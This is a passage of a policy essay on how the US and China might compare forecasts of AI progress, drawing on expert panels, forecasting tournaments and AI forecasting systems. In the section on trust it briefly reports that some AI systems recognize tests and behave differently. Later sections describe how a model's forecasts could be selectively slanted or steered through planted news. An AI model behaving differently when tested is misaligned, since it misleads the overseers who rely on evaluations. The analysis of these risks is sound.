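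The nominees only give technical feedback. A writing team of more than 30 people has full discretion over the text, including how to use that feedback. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any other contributor, or any government. A government can therefore nominate an expert without accepting any of the report's content, which probably makes it easier to join. But this also means that negotiators can't hold another government to the report's findings.

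The disclaimer also allows for dissent without identifying who dissents or from what. The project has described its disagreements by subject. In 2024 the experts disagreed about what AI could already do, how it would develop, and how likely extreme risks were. When the 2025 report came out, Bengio said the experts still disagreed about when AI would surpass people at many tasks and what would follow, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Readers can't tell from these descriptions whether the Chinese and Western experts were on different sides.

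The 2026 report makes factual claims specific enough to be proven wrong. Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. METR's result for Mythos in May, on a similar measure, was over three hours, so even the facts in an annual report can soon go out of date.

The report is much less definite about the future. It allows that by 2030 progress could slow or plateau (perhaps for lack of data or energy), continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. It also draws on new scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. The probabilities in those forecasts come from the institute's forecasters, not from the experts whom China and the other countries nominated.

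### Whether a shared range is agreement

Suppose a worried expert and a skeptical one both sign the sentence about 2030, and both take "plausible" to mean a probability of at least 5%. The worried expert could give dramatic acceleration 90% and each of the other two paths 5%, while the skeptic could give acceleration only 5%. Their forecasts for acceleration would differ by 85 percentage points and their odds by a factor of 171, nearly as large as the factor separating the median skeptic's odds of existential catastrophe from the median concerned participant's.

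A person who thinks the chance of acceleration is 1% couldn't honestly sign a sentence that calls it plausible in this sense. A government whose experts accept the sentence also finds it harder to explain why it has no plan for acceleration. But most of the disagreement described so far would fit inside the range.

The experts' range of forecasts for AI progress to 2030 mainly reflects their disagreement. If they were converging, the range should have narrowed as evidence came in, but from 2024 to 2026 they left the path to 2030 open even as they became more definite about what AI can do. The range also allows for progress to slow, continue or accelerate, so no result could prove it wrong.

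Climate scientists have found a way to make such sentences more informative. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives numerical definitions to terms such as "likely", which means a probability of at least 66%. Governments including those of the United States and China approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, so rival governments can accept published probabilities. But climate forecasts rest on long records and well-tested physics, and AI forecasters have neither. Line-by-line approval would also have given governments a veto over the AI report, which might have made the report even vaguer.

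### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The organizers chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026). Two members are from the United States, two from China and one from Russia. Members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Bengio also chairs this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa.

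In its preliminary report, published in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its members' support for the findings as "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning that it was not unanimous. No member has to endorse every point. Ressa told reporters that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This rule makes the findings easier to accept in both Washington and Beijing, but it excludes the contested forecasts that two bargaining governments most need to compare.

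The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, and it does some of this in a list of evidence gaps. It explains that forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy diverge because people make different assumptions about how widely firms will adopt AI and what new tasks will appear. That fits what Karger and colleagues found among economists. But the panel does not give the competing forecasts in that list or say who holds them.

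Its outlook for AI gives no probabilities or dates. It lists short-term, medium-term and long-term developments, ending with agents that improve themselves and "exponential acceleration of the technology". Unlike the three possibilities in the safety report, these read as stages along one path, which leaves out the view that progress will plateau. The panel had about three months to write the report, so this may not be a considered position.

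The most useful common ground is a measured trend in the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete. The panel cites a finding that this length has been doubling every four to seven months, and says that if this continues, AI agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. METR's figure was 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, so AI would need 3.7 more doublings to complete a 40-hour task. That would happen around August 2027 at the faster rate and July 2028 at the slower one. Two governments that accept the measurements and expect the trend to hold should therefore have forecasts less than a year apart. Their forecasts could differ much more if they disagree about how likely the trend is to hold, which the panel doesn't estimate.

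The panel and the safety report are not independent of each other. Bengio contributed to both, and panel members Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report. When the two documents agree, it is partly because some of the same people read the same studies.

The General Assembly also limited the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to non-military AI. The panel takes this to exclude malicious uses of chemistry and biology where they concern the military domain. Its account therefore leaves out the uses of AI that rival states have most reason to fear from each other. The panel's next annual report will inform a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page.

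### The dialogue between the United States and China

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The two governments described the outcome in similar terms, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, but the White House called the subject "super intelligence" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term, while the Chinese foreign ministry called it AI. The difference is mostly stylistic so far, but forecasts of when "super intelligence" will arrive would vary greatly depending on whether the term meant today's chatbots or something far beyond them.

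Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident or who will staff the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both countries would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into websites without permission. This has already happened in other countries, including Australia, which said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

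If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese system, Beijing would have to judge how likely it was that the attack was deliberate. A message calling it an accident would help little on its own, since a deliberate attacker would send one too. A warning sent before China noticed the attack would be better evidence, since a deliberate attacker would rarely want to give one. Activity logs that China could check would also be better evidence. The channel's ability to calm a crisis may depend on how early the threshold requires a warning and what must come with it.

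Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be a step toward agreeing on how to measure AI. After the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

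The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Shenzhen meeting produced no major breakthrough and that the dispute over American limits on chip exports continued. At the same gathering, Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

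This is what each of the three efforts has produced.

| | Facts | Methods | Range of outcomes | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Many, specific | Reviews existing tests | Slower, steady or faster progress by 2030 | From outside forecasters |
| UN panel | Many, by broad agreement | Lists flaws in existing tests | One sequence of stages, undated | None for that sequence |
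| US–China dialogue | None published | Exchange of testing practices expected | None published | None published |

### Whether Chinese and Western experts forecast differently

Much of the evidence on forecasts doesn't help answer this question. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, for example, surveyed only people based in the US. One older survey, done in 2016 by Katja Grace and colleagues, did compare regions. It asked 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia put the chance at 50% within 30 years, while those who had done so in North America put it at 50% within 74 years.

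That is a large gap, but the survey predates modern language models, and many researchers who studied in Asia work in the United States. The wording of the question also mattered more than where people had studied. When the survey asked some researchers a similar-sounding question, when machines would be able to do every occupation, their 50% date was 122 years away, compared with 45 years for the original question. Translation alone could easily produce a gap of this size in a survey conducted in Chinese and English.

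Unofficial meetings have produced more agreement, though not on forecasts. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio and Yao, met in Beijing and signed a statement on things no AI system should do, such as copy itself without human approval or help people build weapons of mass destruction. Scientists from both sides can evidently agree on what would be dangerous, but the statement doesn't show whether they agree on how probable it is.

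Officials in the two capitals may differ most about who is ahead. McGuire says the United States has the lead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the bargaining model, there is less room for a deal when both governments are hopeful about the race. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, thinks Trump's confidence helps, because a president who believes he is winning feels freer to approve talks. Chan and the model may both be right, since confidence that makes talks easier to start can also make limits harder to accept.

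### Why states are harder to trust than panelists

Governments have to deal with AI companies' secrets as well as their own. The UN panel notes that officials mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. Foreign governments see less. Even a government that discloses everything it knows may accidentally mislead its rival, because some AI systems can recognize when they are being tested and behave differently.

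Governments also have reasons to misstate their forecasts, either to hide their fears in a negotiation or to slow a rival down by exaggerating the danger. Tournament organizers discourage this by scoring forecasts, often with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a government believes an event has a 60% chance and says so, it expects a score of 0.24. If it says 30% instead, it expects 0.33.

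A score difference of 0.09 is trivial compared with better treaty terms, so scoring won't stop a government from misstating a forecast that matters, but it would expose a government that did so habitually. After about 24 independent questions like this one, the results would typically favor a forecast of 60% over one of 30% by about 100 to 1. The rival couldn't tell whether the government had lied or forecast badly, but it would know not to rely on the government's forecasts.

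Experts face pressure too. An American or Chinese scientist who publishes a forecast that contradicts the official position may lose funding or access, even if she serves in a personal capacity. Anonymity helps people speak, as in the AI dialogues Brookings runs, whose participants can report what someone said but not who said it. But scoring each person's record requires knowing which forecasts are theirs. The organizers of a forecasting exercise could use code numbers to track this without publishing names.

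### What a joint forecast could consist of

Two governments could produce something useful without agreeing on a single probability. They would need a list of questions, a judge to decide the answers, separate forecasts from each side, and a record of who was right.

Each question would need a date and definitions that mean the same in both languages. Scores on a shared test would suit a forecast as well as a treaty. The UN panel warns that models can memorize published answers, so the judge would have to keep the test problems secret. Other questions could come from the incident channel, such as how many accidents involving AI agents will cause more than a stated amount of damage in a year. The answer should not come only from the governments, because each could improve its forecasting score by not reporting an accident.

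A judge that both the United States and China would accept is harder to find. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have databases of AI incidents, but China doesn't belong to the OECD, and MIT is American. The UN panel has members from both countries and some legal protection from their governments, but it can't cover military questions and could be slow to rule on a disputed case because it works by broad consensus. A smaller group might work better, with one judge from each country and a third chosen by both. They would have to settle in advance what happens when events don't fit the wording, as happened when the US government restricted two AI models in 2026.

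Each side should submit its forecasts under seal, and the forecasts should be published at the same time without being combined. An average would hide the disagreement and tempt both sides to exaggerate. Suppose the American group believes an event has a 60% chance and the Chinese group 20%, and each wants the published average to match its own view. The Americans then have reason to report 100% and the Chinese 0%, which gives an average of 50% instead of the honest 40%, and the record no longer shows what either group believes. Publishing the spread within each group would also help, because a few Chinese and American forecasters may agree with each other more than with their own colleagues.

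The forecasts would take a long time to score, but each group could also forecast the other's answers, as participants did in the 2022 tournament. Once the answers were unsealed, both governments would learn how well their experts understand the other side, and a government that had badly misjudged its rival's fears would find out before either had made a concession.

People have tried all of these parts on panels, but the work between governments has reached only some of them.

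| Part | On forecasting panels | Between rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed questions | Every month on the standing panel | No published list |
| Agreed judge | The organizers decide | The UN panel has members from both countries, but not this task |
| Separate forecasts | Published for experts, superforecasters and the public | Not part of any of the three efforts |
| Scoring | 38 questions from 2022 | Not part of any of the three efforts |

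The questions on which the two groups differ most would be natural candidates for agreement terms that depend on the outcome, but they are also the ones on which a government has most reason to misstate its view. A first trial would therefore be safer with questions that neither side plans to bargain over, such as scores on a shared test or the number of incidents in third countries. Independent scientists could start before either government signs anything, and about 25 questions with answers due within a year would be enough to start a forecasting record for each side.

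## Whether AI systems could supply a forecast both sides accept

Two governments could put their questions to an AI system instead of assembling panels of experts. AI systems now forecast some kinds of events about as well as the best people, and far more cheaply. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the startup FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. But the two governments would still have to decide whether such a system is good at forecasting AI itself, and whether either government could tamper with it.

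### How well AI systems forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on a test, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Every two weeks the organizers release 1,000 questions and give teams 24 hours to submit forecasts for all of them. Nobody knows the answers yet, so a system can't have memorized them. "Dataset" questions come from regularly updated statistics, such as the monthly number of protests in Niger, and ask about dates from 7 days to 10 years ahead. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The researchers also gave 200 of the questions to superforecasters and members of the public. In 2024, the best language models did about as well as the public and clearly worse than the superforecasters.

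Later models closed most of that gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected from the trend that models would reach parity in late 2026. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from the startup Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's was the first AI system to rank above them on market questions.

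"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google systems the figure is about 15%, so they could easily be slightly less accurate than the superforecasters.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the announcement in *Not So Fast*. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its main objections are sound. It points out that the superforecasters answered their questions once, in 2024, mostly working alone, and that teams of forecasters do better than individuals. The AI systems answer different, newer questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty to compare the two groups. The institute agrees that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time,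 and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy market forecasts. When the researchers showed GPT-4.5 the market's forecasts, it submitted exactly the same number on 26 of 122 questions, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Under the 2024 rules, copying earns a very good provisional score, because the organizers compare a forecast with the latest market price until the answer is known. Good Judgment has not shown that the newest systems copy, but if they do, two governments could learn as much by looking up the price themselves.

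The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests that avoid both problems. Ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions at about the same time, and the organizers hide the professionals' forecasts from the bots. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores so far.

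| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The spring comparison used only 99 questions, and the plausible range for the bots' score ran from −4.9 to 2.4. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot. AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the open Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, but the people who enter it aren't necessarily the best forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, calls such successes "more like exhibition results" than strict contests. Still, the live contests and ForecastBench both indicate that the best AI systems are now about as accurate as very good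 human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months.

### Forecasts of AI itself

Nearly all of this record concerns events a few months away, and few of the questions are about AI. Alexander reports that both AI systems and top human forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One failure he cites is their summer 2026 forecast of a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

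He describes two explanations for the misses. One is that AI abilities tend to rise together, so the misses reflect a single piece of bad luck that needn't happen again. The other is that AI is an unusual subject. Good forecasters normally start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, but for AI it may work better to reason from a broad idea, such as that larger models keep getting better. Someone who accepts the first explanation can trust an AI forecaster as it is, while someone who accepts the second should expect its forecasts to stay too low. Skeptics and worried people will probably disagree about these explanations much as they disagree about AI, and therefore about whether to trust the forecaster.

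Operators can even write one side's view into a model's instructions. Metaculus tells its own bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. That is sensible advice for predicting how many cars Tesla will deliver next quarter, but it is very close to the assumption that separated the skeptics from the concerned group in 2023. The opposite instruction doesn't work well either. Experts at the institute told Alexander that a model instructed to assume fast AI progress just raises all its AI-related estimates without working out the consequences. So two governments can't easily have one model reason from each side's assumptions in turn.

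Negotiators also need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a serious AI accident is if both countries accept a limit and how likely it is if they don't. About a year before Alexander wrote, the institute tested AI systems and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the systems were still worse at conditional forecasting than top superforecasters.

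Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. For example, countries might sign a treaty limiting AI because accidents have become common. Accidents could then be more frequent in futures with the treaty than in those without it, even if the treaty prevents some. The institute is using a computer strategy game to study whether AI systems can tell causes from coincidences. Researchers can replay the game from the same point with a single change.

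An AI system could build a record of forecasts about AI if organizers regularly asked it to predict the next few months of test results. The early evidence on such questions favors simple methods. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster on the institute's panel expected AI to beat the ForecastBench superforecasters by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The institute's straight-line extrapolation pointed to parity in late 2026, and several systems had roughly reached it by July. Parity is easier to reach than a clear win, so the superforecasters' date may still prove right.

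### What a shared model would settle

If two governments give identical copies of a model the same question and evidence, and remove any randomness from its answers, both get the same forecast. The copies share every assumption the model learned in training, so they have the common prior that Aumann's theorem requires.

But each government still has its own prior and decides how much weight to give the AI model's forecast as evidence. In the bargaining model, state A puts its chance of winning at 70%, while state B puts A's chance at 40%. Each would lose 0.1 by competing, so no deal is possible until their forecasts are within 20 points of each other. Suppose each state now averages its own forecast with the AI model's, giving its own two thirds of the weight.

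| Model's forecast that A wins | A's new forecast | B's new forecast | A's share in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 30% | 0.40 |
| 55% | 65% | 45% | 0.55 |
| 90% | 77% | 57% | 0.67 |

The gap falls from 30 points to 20 in every row because both sides move the same fraction of the way toward the same number. A deal becomes possible even if the model is badly wrong, and a random number would work just as well if both sides trusted it. But the forecast does affect the terms of the deal. Each three-point change in it shifts the share by about one point, or more if the two sides give the model more weight, so each government would want a model that favors it.

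Both sides also have to trust the model. If the model's forecast is 55% and B ignores it, A has to put two thirds of its weight on the model before a deal is possible, and A then gets only 0.5. A government that trusts the model more than its rival does will get worse terms.

The governments would then argue about the model instead of about AI, probably beginning with who trained it and on what. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, note that developers train most language models largely on English and Western sources, which probably shape the models' assumptions. Officials in Beijing could reasonably doubt such a model's forecast of who will win a technological race, and American officials could have similar doubts about a Chinese model.

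Comparing scores would answer only part of this objection. In spring 2026, Metaculus ranked 65 of its own bots, which ran different models with the same instructions. The leader, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, averaged 11.3. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek came fifth with an average of 7.2, and the two margins of error overlapped. Models from both countries can forecast ordinary events well, but a model that does so could still be slanted on the few questions that divide the two governments.

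The evidence would be another source of dispute, because neither government will give its secrets to a system the other can examine. The shared forecast would then rest on public information, and each side would adjust it privately for what it knows. Both could instead put their secrets into a sealed machine that releases only a number. But B could estimate what the number would have been without A's secrets and learn something about them from the difference, just as Ben learned from Ana's announcements which states to rule out. Either side could also enter false information.

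The companies that build the strongest models, such as OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, also have a stake in the forecast, because they would gain or lose from a treaty that limits AI. A company could bias its model on the subject without anyone intending to.

### One model, two models or several

If the governments choose a single model, they should record its exact version, its instructions and every source it used, so that each government can rerun the forecast on its own computers. If the results match, nobody altered that run, but the model itself could still be biased.

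Scoring forecasts against outcomes can reveal some biases. If a model gave 55% whenever the right forecast was 50%, about 900 independent questions with known answers would typically be enough to detect the bias at odds of 100 to 1. A benchmark like ForecastBench could supply that many within months. But anyone who wanted to influence a treaty would tilt only the forecasts that matter to it and leave the rest accurate. Those few questions may not have answers for ten years, so a good record on other questions would offer little protection.

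Outsiders could also change the forecast without altering the model. Many forecasting systems search the news, and either government could plant articles for them to find. Some also follow prediction markets. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast US interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. According to the system's explanation of one forecast, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. If a system copies a small market, a government could shift the forecast by betting in that market, and its losses might be tiny compared with the value of better treaty terms.

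Each government could instead use its own model and have the two models exchange estimates. Almost any state could afford this. The winner of the 2026 Metaculus Cup, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. Each government would trust its own model more, but separately trained models have no common prior, so the exchange needn't end in agreement. The procedures of Collina and colleagues, which need only calibration, would suit AI systems better than people because a system can answer thousands of questions with known answers. But the problem of a single distant question would remain. Each government could also instruct its model not to change its estimate.

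Separate models could also create new private information. The Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes Veniamin Veselovsky, a cofounder of the forecasting company Preseen, who is a little scared that "maybe Russia or China has better systems". A government with a better forecaster knows more than its rivals about how the competition will go, and it has the reasons Fearon described to hide what it knows.

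Averaging the forecasts of several models would make tampering harder. Metaculus found in spring 2026 that the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. The governments should therefore use a few models that have done well on earlier questions.

They should also take the median of the forecasts, which limits the effect of tampering with one model. Suppose five models give 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%, and someone tampers with the first so that it gives 100%. The mean rises from 40% to 54%, but the median rises only to 45%. This protection fails if one side controls three of the five models. The median also can't correct an error that all the models share, such as underestimating AI. Giving the same model different search tools would probably not help much,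 since Metaculus ran eleven bots this way and found no clear difference in their scores.

### Persuading and informing

Officials who get a forecast from an AI system will probably also ask it questions, and the conversation may change their minds. Experiments show that such conversations change minds fairly easily, at least among members of the public.

Boissin and colleagues asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject. The 955 people in the final sample rated their confidence in the belief from 0 to 100, then had a short chat with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to lower that confidence. Average confidence fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and by 5 for the other beliefs. The researchers told some people that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, and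 this made no significant difference. They conclude that the facts lowered participants' confidence, regardless of who participants thought was presenting them.

If that is right, a well-sourced argument from a rival's model might still persuade an official. But no participant had reason to see the model as an adversary's tool. The experiment also had no group that rated a belief twice without chatting about it, so some of the fall in ratings may have come from asking participants again.

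Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each debate lasted about ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a side to argue and either a person or GPT-4 as an opponent. They also randomly chose whether the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

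With the personal details, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between people. Without the details, GPT-4 did about as well as human opponents. On the topics people felt most strongly about, the advantage was not statistically significant, so the results may not carry over to experts who have argued about AI for years. But a government's system could know far more about a foreign negotiator than those six facts.

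Boissin and colleagues chose beliefs that experts reject, so their chats moved people toward expert opinion. Salvi and colleagues instead assigned GPT-4's side at random, so it argued for a proposition with some people and against it with others, and it can't have been right both times. If a system could move someone equally far in either direction, her change of mind has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is no evidence for either side. An official whose estimated probability of catastrophe rises from 10% to 25% after an hour with a model should therefore ask how far it would have fallen if the operator had given the model the opposite instructions.

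The facts an AI system presents can be informative, but its selection of them can mislead even if all of them are true. Suppose there are ten independent findings about AI risk. Five should each double the odds a listener gives to catastrophe, and five should each halve them, so all ten together change nothing. If a model accurately presents only the five alarming findings, a listener who thinks she has heard everything will multiply her odds by 32, and a forecast of 10% will rise to 78%.

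A rival's model could be useful for finding omissions. Each government could instruct its own system to list what the other side's account left out, and officials could read both lists before talking to either model. If they also wrote down their own forecasts beforehand, they could see how much those forecasts had changed and which finding had changed them.

### Designing tests and finding common wording

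AI systems can also help people who disagree without supplying a forecast. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a dispute between two camps of psychologists. People tend to overestimate how many faces in a picture belong to an ethnic minority. The camps disagreed about whether people overestimate more when that group is also a minority where they live.

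The team used language models to collect and organize each camp's claims, find the central disagreements and draft experiments that could settle them. The team then refined the drafts into two preregistered experiments, which varied the ethnicity of both the minority faces and the participants' communities. People overestimated the group more when it was also a minority in their own community. After the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

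The convergence came after the data arrived, so it doesn't show that the AI system persuaded anyone. The team didn't compare the project with one run without AI, so it can't say how much the language models contributed. Unlike people forecasting AI, the psychologists could also run a decisive experiment and see the result soon afterwards.

The same method could still help with questions about AI, where the 2023 collaboration found no crux that would close much of the gap. A language model could draft thousands of candidate questions, and people from both camps could estimate how much each answer would change their forecasts. Neither camp would have to trust the model's judgment, because each could reject any question it thought was bad. A government that suspected the drafts were slanted could add its own questions.

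AI systems have also acted as mediators. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a trial in which a language model read the opinions of people in small groups on a political or social issue and drafted a statement that the whole group might accept. It revised the draft after the participants criticized it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and after the discussions many moved toward a shared position.

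Those groups argued about what society should do, and a compromise everyone accepts can be a good answer to that kind of question. In a forecast, though, agreed wording can hide disagreement. A mediator looking for a sentence that both Washington and Beijing will sign could easily settle on something as broad as the International AI Safety Report's outlook for 2030. The two governments would learn more by having the mediator find the question on which their probabilities differ most and word it in a way both accept.
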